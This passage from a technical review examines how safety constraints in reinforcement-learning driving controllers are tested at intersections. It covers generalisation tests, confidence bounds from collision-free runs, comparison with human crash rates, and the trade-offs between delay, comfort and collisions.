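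*TerraZero* (2026) reports that its self-play policy outscored the best dedicated planners on val14, a standard set of nuPlan scenes, again without retraining. The paper describes val14 as a test of in-distribution urban driving, since it samples common types of scenario. The researchers also chose the policy's reward and vehicle settings for each benchmark. The result shows that the policy transfers to another simulator, but it doesn't test rare behaviour.

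Self-play may also matter less than the variety and amount of training. *DriveZero* (2026) compares a policy that trained alone among recorded and rule-based traffic with versions that trained alongside up to ten copies of themselves. The self-play versions had no consistent advantage across six evaluations, even though they received twice as many training updates. The experiment was much smaller than Gigaflow's, and the copies controlled only vehicles, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit at larger scale.

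*SPACeR* (2025) points out that a policy trained only with copies of itself may also fail to coordinate with people. For example, the copies might settle on a convention that whoever reaches the junction faster goes first. A pedestrian on a crossing doesn't know this convention and expects the car to stop. *SPACeR* therefore adds a reward for acting like a model trained on human driving.

Another option is to retrain for each new place. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) continues self-play on a map of the new city, without recordings of local drivers. This could help with unfamiliar junctions, but the map doesn't show local habits, such as how readily drivers stop for pedestrians. Retraining also doesn't show that the original policy would have been safe there.

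### Tests that stay close to the training conditions

Results from several manoeuvres or many test episodes do not necessarily show that a controller generalises. Lian and colleagues report results in left turns, right turns and straight crossings for BAP-SRL, which gives the cyclist priority during training. All three manoeuvres are part of the training task and take place at the same signalised intersection in one CARLA town. The red-light-running cyclist and the two difficult vehicles follow the same script throughout.

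The policy could therefore have learned the scripted scenario, for example by expecting the cyclist to move only when the car is 25 metres away. It would then do well in the test but might react too late to a cyclist who starts when the car is 12 metres away. Lian and colleagues could check this without retraining by changing the trigger distance, the speeds and the share of cyclists who hesitate, and by replacing the cyclist with a pedestrian.

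Several other studies use new episodes from familiar conditions:

- Krasowski and colleagues trained and tested their shielded policy on recordings from the same three German intersections.
- Li and Okhrin tested EthicAR on 75 scenes that it hadn't seen, but they came from the same collection as the training scenes.
- The simulated people in Bouton and colleagues' 10,000 runs moved according to the model that the safety calculation assumed.

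Tests under the training conditions are necessary, because a controller that fails in familiar conditions is unlikely to do better in unfamiliar ones. However, these tests can't measure how much protection the constraints provide when conditions change.

### What zero collisions show

Even under familiar conditions, a test without a collision leaves some risk open. The rule of thumb used in "Limits enforced on every action", 3/n for n clean runs, comes from a short calculation. If the true probability of a collision is p per run, the probability of n independent runs without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

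(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Bouton and colleagues' 10,000 simulated runs give an upper bound of 0.03% on the collision rate, or about one collision in 3,300 runs. That bound applies only to the controller, intersection and simulated people used in those runs.

The bound is much weaker for any situation that came up in only some of the runs. Suppose a test of 10,000 runs with a mixture of traffic produces no collisions:

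| Situation | Runs that include it | 95% upper bound on its collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| A pedestrian is present (5% of runs) | 500 | 0.6% |
| A cyclist runs the red light (0.1% of runs) | 10 | 26% |

A controller could hit one in five of the cyclists who run the light and still have about an 11% chance of passing this test without a collision. If such cyclists are more common in another city, 10,000 clean runs in total do not show that the controller would be safe there. Test designers should therefore report the number of runs with each type of participant, and stage enough of the rare situations to give a useful bound on the collision rate for each type.

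Human drivers set a demanding standard. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, and police record roughly 6 million crashes. The injury and death figures below are NHTSA's for 2024.

| Event in the United States | Number per year | Miles driven per event |
|---|---|---|
| Crash of any kind recorded by the police | about 6 million | 550,000 |
| Pedestrian injured | 71,635 | 46 million |
| Cyclist injured | 52,887 | 62 million |
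| Pedestrian killed | 7,080 | 470 million |
| Cyclist killed | 1,103 | 3 billion |

To compare these rates with simulated crossings, suppose a car passes one intersection per mile and every pedestrian injury happens at an intersection, an assumption that favors the controller. Human drivers then injure a pedestrian about once in 46 million crossings. The bound from 10,000 clean runs is almost 14,000 times as high. Showing with 95% confidence that a controller injures pedestrians no more often than human drivers do would take about 138 million crossings without an injury.

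The comparison is inexact because simulated crossings are usually busier than real ones, and a simulator counts every contact, while many minor collisions are never reported to the police. But these differences would have to be huge to close the gap. Even for crashes of any kind, the bound is about 165 times the human rate of one per 550,000 miles.

Gigaflow drove 3 million kilometres (about 1.9 million miles) between incidents in simulation, more than three times the human figure. Most of the crashes in the table happened among real drivers, in real weather and with real limits on what people could see, so the two figures would be comparable only if the simulator reproduced all of these at the right frequency.

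### Crash records by type of road user

Driving on real roads exposes a controller to all the differences from its training conditions at once, but the road tests by Isele and colleagues and by Guan and colleagues were small and give no collision rates.

Fleets of driverless taxis provide far more data. In a peer-reviewed study that appeared in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, Waymo's own researchers compared 56.7 million miles without a human driver with human driving in the same areas. Crashes with a reported injury were less frequent by

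- 92% for crashes with pedestrians,
- 82% for crashes with cyclists,
- 82% for crashes with motorcyclists, and
- 96% for crashes between vehicles at intersections.

These are large reductions on real streets, and the crash counts come from reports that NHTSA requires. The percentages don't show that Waymo protects pedestrians better than cyclists, because they are uncertain with so few crashes of each type, and each is relative to a different human crash rate.

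The reductions also can't be attributed to constraints in reinforcement learning. Whether or not its planner uses reinforcement learning, a driverless car has sensors on all sides, has no driver who might be drunk or looking at a phone, and can keep to the speed limit. Waymo also chooses where its cars operate and updates their software, which could also affect the results.

To isolate the effect of a constraint, the company would have to compare two versions of its software that differ only in that constraint. It could do this without putting anybody at risk by running both versions through recorded encounters in a simulator where other road users react realistically. It could then count collisions and near misses separately for pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles.

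## What safety costs in time and comfort at intersections

Judging a low collision rate also requires knowing how long the car took to cross, how often it failed to cross, and how smoothly it drove, because a car can avoid hitting anyone by never leaving the stop line.

### Measures of delay and comfort

| Measure | What it records | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Time to cross | seconds from the approach or the stop line to the far side | runs that ended in a crash or never finished |
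| Average speed | speed over the whole run | whether the car waited once or crawled throughout |
| Timeouts | share of runs still unfinished at the time limit | how long the car would have gone on waiting |
| Average jerk | how quickly the acceleration changes | one violent stop in a long, smooth run |
| Hard braking | how often braking exceeds a threshold, such as 3 m/s² | constant small corrections |
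| Disruption to others | how much other road users have to brake or wait | the ego vehicle's own delay |

Lian and colleagues report time, speed and jerk, while Bouton and colleagues report only time. Ren and colleagues report time and a comfort index based on acceleration, and Li and Okhrin report acceleration and jerk but no crossing times. None of the four groups measures how much the ego vehicle makes other drivers brake.

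Time to cross can mislead when it covers only successful runs, as it does in Lian and colleagues' results. Suppose half of all crossings are easy and take 14 seconds. In the other half, a cyclist rides out and a careful car needs 20 seconds. A careful policy completes every crossing and averages 17 seconds. A reckless policy hits every cyclist, so only its easy crossings count and it averages 14 seconds. The careful policy appears 21% slower, although both policies take the same time on the easy crossings.

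Timeouts distort the average in the same way. If a car crosses in 14 seconds when the junction is clear but waits until a 60-second limit in 40% of runs, its average over completed crossings is still 14 seconds. Counting each timeout as 60 seconds raises the average to about 32 seconds, which is still too low because the car had not finished crossing when those runs ended. A fairer test would run both policies in identical traffic, compare times only where both get across, and report crashes and timeouts separately.

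### BAP-SRL's results for speed and comfort

The table gives the results of Lian and colleagues' staged test, in which a cyclist runs the red light while one car follows closely and another drives alongside. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) is a second unconstrained method, and constrained update projection (CUP) is another constrained one.

| Method | Collisions | Time to goal | Average speed | Average jerk |
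|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) | 44.0% | 14.68 s | 14.2 km/h | 4.00 m/s³ |
| TRPO | 30.5% | 14.84 s | 14.1 km/h | 4.02 m/s³ |
| Lagrangian, GradS | 46.0% | 15.03 s | 12.8 km/h | 3.92 m/s³ |
| CUP | 34.3% | 15.73 s | 13.4 km/h | 4.19 m/s³ |
| Lagrangian, random choice (CRPO) | 16.5% | 16.72 s | 12.8 km/h | 3.33 m/s³ |
| BAP-SRL | 9.0% | 16.88 s | 13.3 km/h | 4.66 m/s³ |
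| Lagrangian, min-max | 26.3% | 17.36 s | 11.1 km/h | 3.35 m/s³ |
| CPO | 34.3% | 17.59 s | 11.0 km/h | 2.55 m/s³ |
| Plain Lagrangian | 23.0% | 17.85 s | 11.2 km/h | 3.29 m/s³ |

BAP-SRL took 2.2 seconds (15%) longer per crossing than PPO without a constraint, and its jerk was about a sixth higher. For a car that makes 20 crossings a day, the delay adds up to 44 seconds. BAP-SRL was a second faster than the plain Lagrangian method, so Lian and colleagues' claim that it lowers collision rates without compromising efficiency is true compared with that method, but not compared with PPO.

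The 15% probably overstates the delay in comparable crossings. PPO completed 56% of its runs and BAP-SRL 91%, and in many of the additional runs the cyclist presumably rode out and the car had to wait. The paper gives no timeout rate, but its success rates for the three manoeuvres and its collision rates together account for every run, so timeouts don't distort this comparison.

CPO was the smoothest method and one of the slowest, yet it collided in 34% of runs. Its success rates are consistent with 5 successes in 16 left turns, 14 in 22 right turns and 27 in 32 attempts to go straight. Its time to goal therefore mostly reflects successful runs that went straight, and would probably be even longer with an equal mix of manoeuvres.

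Driving slowly doesn't help if the car still fails to yield, and it can prolong the danger. At CPO's average speed, a car 4.8 metres long takes 2.2 seconds to clear a bicycle lane 2 metres wide, compared with 1.7 seconds at PPO's average speed. Low jerk can also be a bad sign, because jerk stays low before a collision if the car doesn't brake for the cyclist.

Lian and colleagues attribute BAP-SRL's high jerk to the braking needed to resolve conflicts. Such braking can explain the increase over PPO but not the high level overall. An average jerk of 4.66 metres per second cubed over 16.88 seconds means the acceleration changes by a total of 79 metres per second squared. Braking at 6 metres per second squared and then releasing the brake contributes only 12. PPO's total is 59, so the difference equals one or two hard stops per run. Most of the rest must come from smaller, frequent changes in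 steering and acceleration.

The reward in this experiment has no comfort term, so training never encouraged smooth driving and the high jerk may be avoidable. Random choice among constraints took almost the same time as BAP-SRL and produced 29% less jerk, but it hit the cyclist more often.

A controller can be both safer and quicker, as in one left turn that the researchers chose as an illustration. The plain Lagrangian policy accelerated hard at first and had to brake heavily when a cyclist appeared. BAP-SRL started more gently, held a medium speed as it approached the cyclist, and finished sooner.

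### Comfort and delay in two other simulations

Ren and colleagues ran each controller 100 times and timed each crossing from the stop line. Their comfort index is the root mean square of the car's forward and sideways acceleration, so lower is better.

| Controller | Time to pass | Comfort index | Collisions | Red lights run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, all observed participants | 24.5 s | 2.63 | 1 | 0 |
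| Learned, fixed number of nearest participants | 25.7 s | 3.96 | 8 | 3 |
| Rule-based | 66.2 s | 4.34 | 2 | 0 |

The rule-based driver took nearly three times as long as the learned controllers because it stopped more often to let others go first. The extra 40 seconds did not make it measurably safer. The two learned controllers differ only in how they represent the traffic, and the better representation improved comfort and reduced collisions without adding time. Improving safety therefore doesn't always mean giving up time or comfort, because a controller that represents the traffic poorly can be worse on all three.

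For EthicAR, Li and Okhrin treat acceleration below 1 metre per second squared as comfortable and up to 2 as tolerable. They treat jerk up to 1 metre per second cubed as comfortable and between 1 and 3 as less comfortable. By these standards, every policy in the BAP-SRL experiment except CPO drove very uncomfortably, though the comparison is rough because the two papers may calculate jerk differently.

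Protecting others didn't make EthicAR's ride rougher. The ride stayed within the comfortable range in ethical mode, while selfish mode, which counts only the risk to the ego vehicle, had slightly higher acceleration and some mildly uncomfortable jerk. Much of the smoothness comes from a jerk penalty and a planner that produces smooth curves, which both modes share.

How much EthicAR's caution delays the car is unknown. All versions of the controller reached a similar total reward in training, which includes speed and progress, so the delay may be small. But staying behind a cyclist, as EthicAR does in one test scene, can be slow. Covering 200 metres at 20 km/h takes 22 seconds longer than at 50 km/h. In another scene, EthicAR has the right of way but lets a car turn into the road ahead of it. The policy without a risk cost keeps going and collides with that car.

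### The frontier between collisions and delay

Bouton and colleagues made the clearest comparison, because they tried many reward settings instead of one. Their shield masks any action whose calculated risk is too high, and the policy learns to cross quickly using the remaining actions. The table gives the average number of simulation steps needed for a left turn.

| Policy | Pedestrian only | Car only | Both |
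|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 41.8 | 26.6 | 42.1 |
| Reinforcement learning with a collision penalty | 22.7 | 14.8 | 22.2 |
| Random choice among permitted actions | 77.1 | 76.3 | 87.3 |
| Reinforcement learning with the mask | 17.2 | 22.4 | 28.5 |

With both a car and a pedestrian present, the mask made the turn take 28% longer and reduced collisions from 0.96% to none in 10,000 runs. With only a car, the turn took 52% longer. With only a pedestrian, the masked policy was 24% faster than the penalised one and also safer. The penalised policy therefore wasn't the best compromise in that case, however one weighs time against collisions, so its training must have been imperfect. The mask made the task easier by removing the need to learn which actions cause crashes.

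Some of the delay when both another car and a pedestrian are present may also be avoidable. For example, if the other car stops for the pedestrian, the ego vehicle may have an opening that the program's separate checks for car and pedestrian don't detect.

The researchers then varied the collision penalty from 1 to 5 times the reward for finishing, and the penalty for each step from 0 to 0.05. They plotted collision rate against crossing time for the resulting policies. The best combinations form a **Pareto frontier**, along which one measure can improve only if the other gets worse. The mask gave combinations of safety and speed that no setting of the penalties reached. A collision penalty of 1.5 times the reward for finishing gave the safest policy that crossed at least as fast as choosing permitted actions at random.

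### Waiting for larger gaps

Neither Ren and colleagues nor Lian and colleagues measured how much delay their special protection for pedestrians or cyclists causes. Ren and colleagues kept their distances fixed. Lian and colleagues removed the cyclist's priority in one test but reported only collisions, success rates and reward.

A simple calculation gives an idea of the cost. Suppose pedestrians cross the ego vehicle's path at random moments, at an average rate of q per second, and the car needs a gap of T seconds. Its average wait is

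(e^(qT) − 1 − qT) / q

A wider margin requires a longer gap between pedestrians, because both the last one and the next one must be further away before the car goes. At a walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, each additional 0.7 metres of margin adds half a second at each end of the gap, or one second in total.

| Extra margin | Gap needed | Wait at 400 pedestrians an hour | Wait at 800 | Wait at 1,600 |
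|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 s | 1.0 s | 2.4 s | 7.1 s |
| 0.7 m | 5 s | 1.7 s | 4.2 s | 13.5 s |
| 1.4 m | 6 s | 2.5 s | 6.6 s | 24.1 s |
| 2.8 m | 8 s | 4.9 s | 14.1 s | 68.5 s |

The same safety margin can add less than a second of waiting at a quiet crossing and more than six seconds at a busy one. In Ren and colleagues' simulation, the required distance from a pedestrian is 45 centimetres greater than that from a vehicle. If a car would otherwise need a 4-second gap, this difference would add about one second of waiting at 800 pedestrians an hour and nearly four at 1,600. Actual waits could be shorter because pedestrians often cross in groups, which leaves longer gaps between them. The formula also assumes that nobody lets the car go first.

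### Freezing

In a dense crowd, the gap the car needs may never come, so the car stays put. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. Predicting further ahead makes it worse, because the area pedestrians could reach grows with time. Ignoring that people may react to the car also makes it worse. Freezing appears in the results as timeouts, such as the 88% timeout rate for Li and colleagues' fixed filter in dense left turns.

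Ranking safety above progress can also cause freezing. According to *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, a controller that applies this ranking strictly may choose a negligible gain in clearance over a large gain in progress, and so stay still. To prevent this, the paper sets a tolerance for each objective. A network predicts the range of outcomes for each action, and the program scores the action by how far that range falls short of the best outcomes available. Two actions count as equally safe if their safety scores differ by less than the tolerance, and the controller can then choose between them using a lower-ranked objective such as progress.

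Suppose waiting has a safety score of −0.20 and creeping forward has −0.25. With a tolerance of 0.1 the car can creep forward, and with 0.01 it waits. The paper reports more successful runs and fewer collisions in CARLA than with two standard methods. But the program rescales its predictions before comparing them, so a tolerance of 0.1 doesn't correspond to a fixed distance or collision risk. A designer would have to run tests to learn how much risk a given tolerance allows.

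Penalising the car for waiting also gets it moving. In an earlier experiment by Isele and co-authors, a larger penalty for timing out produced a faster but riskier policy, according to *Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving* (Kamran, Engelgeh and colleagues, 2021).

### Late braking and rear-end collisions

How hard the car has to brake depends on how early it reacts. If it is travelling at speed v and would reach a conflict in T seconds, it can stop in time by braking at

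v / 2T

The table applies this to a car at 36 km/h, excluding reaction time. The last column shows how far a pedestrian could walk in the same time at 2 metres per second.

| Warning time | Braking needed | Distance a pedestrian could walk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 5.0 m/s² | 2 m |
| 1.5 s | 3.3 m/s² | 3 m |
| 2.5 s | 2.0 m/s² | 5 m |
| 5 s | 1.0 m/s² | 10 m |

To brake comfortably, the car has to respond to people who are still far from its path, and most of them will never step into it. If it waits until the danger is clear, it brakes less often but much harder. The risk cost in BAP-SRL starts when the time to collision falls to 1.5 seconds, which leaves little time for gentle braking unless the policy learns to anticipate danger earlier.

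If a shield intervenes only when emergency braking is the last safe option, every intervention is an emergency stop. Kamran and colleagues point out that allowing it to brake at 10 metres per second squared makes interventions rare but unpleasant for passengers.

Sudden stops also endanger whoever is behind. Suppose both cars travel at 36 km/h, and the following driver reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If the ego vehicle brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the following driver needs a gap of about 17 metres to avoid hitting it. If it brakes at 3.3, about 8 metres is enough. A driver following 1.5 seconds behind has a gap of 15 metres, which is enough only for the gentler stop. A stop for no visible reason, such as one caused by a false alarm, is more dangerous because the driver behind has no warning and may react later.

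### Reducing interference from a safety check

Kamran and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make a shield intervene less often. Their simulated car crosses or merges at intersections where parked vehicles or other obstacles block part of the view. The shield checks each action as if a hidden car were approaching at top speed from just beyond the visible area. It permits the action only if the simulated car could afterwards either stop at least half a metre before the conflict area or leave that area at least half a second before the other car arrives.

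The first test used a rule-based policy that always picks the fastest permitted action or, when none is permitted, the emergency manoeuvre with the lowest jerk. Raising the limit on emergency jerk made crossings faster but rougher. The same safety check applied throughout, so the resulting curve shows the trade-off between time and comfort with that check in place.

The learned policy gets 1 point for reaching its goal and loses λ points if it proposes an unsafe action, which also ends the training episode. (This λ is a fixed penalty, not a Lagrange multiplier.) Suppose that going now gets the car to its goal in 40 steps instead of 50. With a discount factor of 0.99, the goal is worth 0.669 points instead of 0.605. If p is the probability that the check intervenes immediately, going pays when

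p < 0.064 / (0.669 + λ)

The policy's chance of an intervention is 8.3% with λ at 0.1, 3.8% with λ at 1 and 0.6% with λ at 10, but a large λ also leads to long waits.

A single λ may suit one level of sensor noise but be too cautious or too risky for another. The researchers therefore train a network that predicts the whole range of possible rewards, not only the average. Suppose waiting reliably yields a reward of 0.60, while going yields 0.67 in 97% of cases and −1 in the other 3%. Going has the higher average, 0.62, but its worst 25% of outcomes average only 0.47, so a car set to judge actions by those outcomes would wait. The designer can change this setting while the car is driving, without retraining the network.

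The learned policy needed far fewer interventions than the rule-based one (50 to 83% fewer, according to Kamran's later thesis) but took slightly longer to cross. Both have to satisfy the same check, but the rule-based policy drives as fast as the check allows and so keeps reaching its limits, while the learned policy slows down earlier. The learned policy was 8 seconds faster on average than a standard learner that predicts only average rewards, a time saving of 40 to 50% according to the thesis.

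The check's worst-case scenarios involve only vehicles. Pedestrians can change direction within a step, so learning to anticipate the interventions they cause would probably be harder.

### What each setting changes

| Setting | Effect of making it stricter | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty (higher) | the policy accepts less risk for each second saved | the car never sets off |
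| Cost limit (lower) | the Lagrange multiplier rises until costs fall | the policy can't meet the limit, or training stops too early |
| Radius around a participant (larger) | wider passing distances and longer waits for a gap | normal passing in adjacent lanes breaks the constraint |
| Static priority (higher for cyclists) | the policy brakes for cyclists even if another risk rises | more collisions from behind or the side |
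| Prediction horizon (longer) | earlier and gentler braking | more false alarms, because predictions get worse with time |
| Emergency braking or jerk limit (lower) | gentler interventions that start earlier | slow crossings, or no permitted action |

Because a safety radius doesn't change with the ego vehicle's speed, it can cause delay where there is little danger. A limit on expected harm allows closer passes at low speed, so it probably protects pedestrians in slow traffic with less delay. Static priority mainly determines whose risk the policy reduces first, so its drawback may be rear-end collisions rather than delay.

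The settings also interact. A larger radius, for example, may have no effect if the penalty for entering it is tiny. To learn what one setting does, the designer has to hold the others fixed, train several policies at each value, and test them all in the same traffic.

### Reading a trade-off curve

In Lian and colleagues' table, the plain Lagrangian method, min-max and CPO are all slower than BAP-SRL and collide more often, so there is no reason to choose them on these two measures. The same is true of CUP and GradS compared with TRPO. That leaves PPO, TRPO, random choice and BAP-SRL on the frontier, meaning that no other method in the table beats any of them on both crossing time and collisions.

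The slope of the frontier shows the trade-off between crossing time and collisions. Switching from TRPO to random choice adds 1.9 seconds per successful crossing and avoids 14 collisions per hundred runs. Switching from random choice to BAP-SRL avoids another 7.5, and the difference in time could easily be due to chance. When jerk is also counted, CPO returns to the frontier because it is the smoothest method. Few people would choose it with a collision rate of 34%, so being on the frontier doesn't make a policy acceptable.

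A single score hides these choices. Suppose the score adds the time to goal and a fixed number of seconds for each expected collision. BAP-SRL then scores better than TRPO if each collision adds more than about 9.5 seconds. Any reasonable value is far higher, so BAP-SRL is the easy choice in this staged test, where collisions are extremely common.

The trade-off is much harder to judge at the collision rates expected on real roads. If a safer policy takes 2.2 seconds longer per crossing and lowers the collision rate from two per million crossings to one, it adds about 610 hours of driving time for each collision avoided, plus the delay to everyone behind. Whether that is worthwhile depends on who would have been hit and how fast the car would have been going. The curve should therefore show collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles separately, ideally with the impact speeds. A designer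 can then set a maximum collision rate for each type and choose the fastest policy that stays below all of them.
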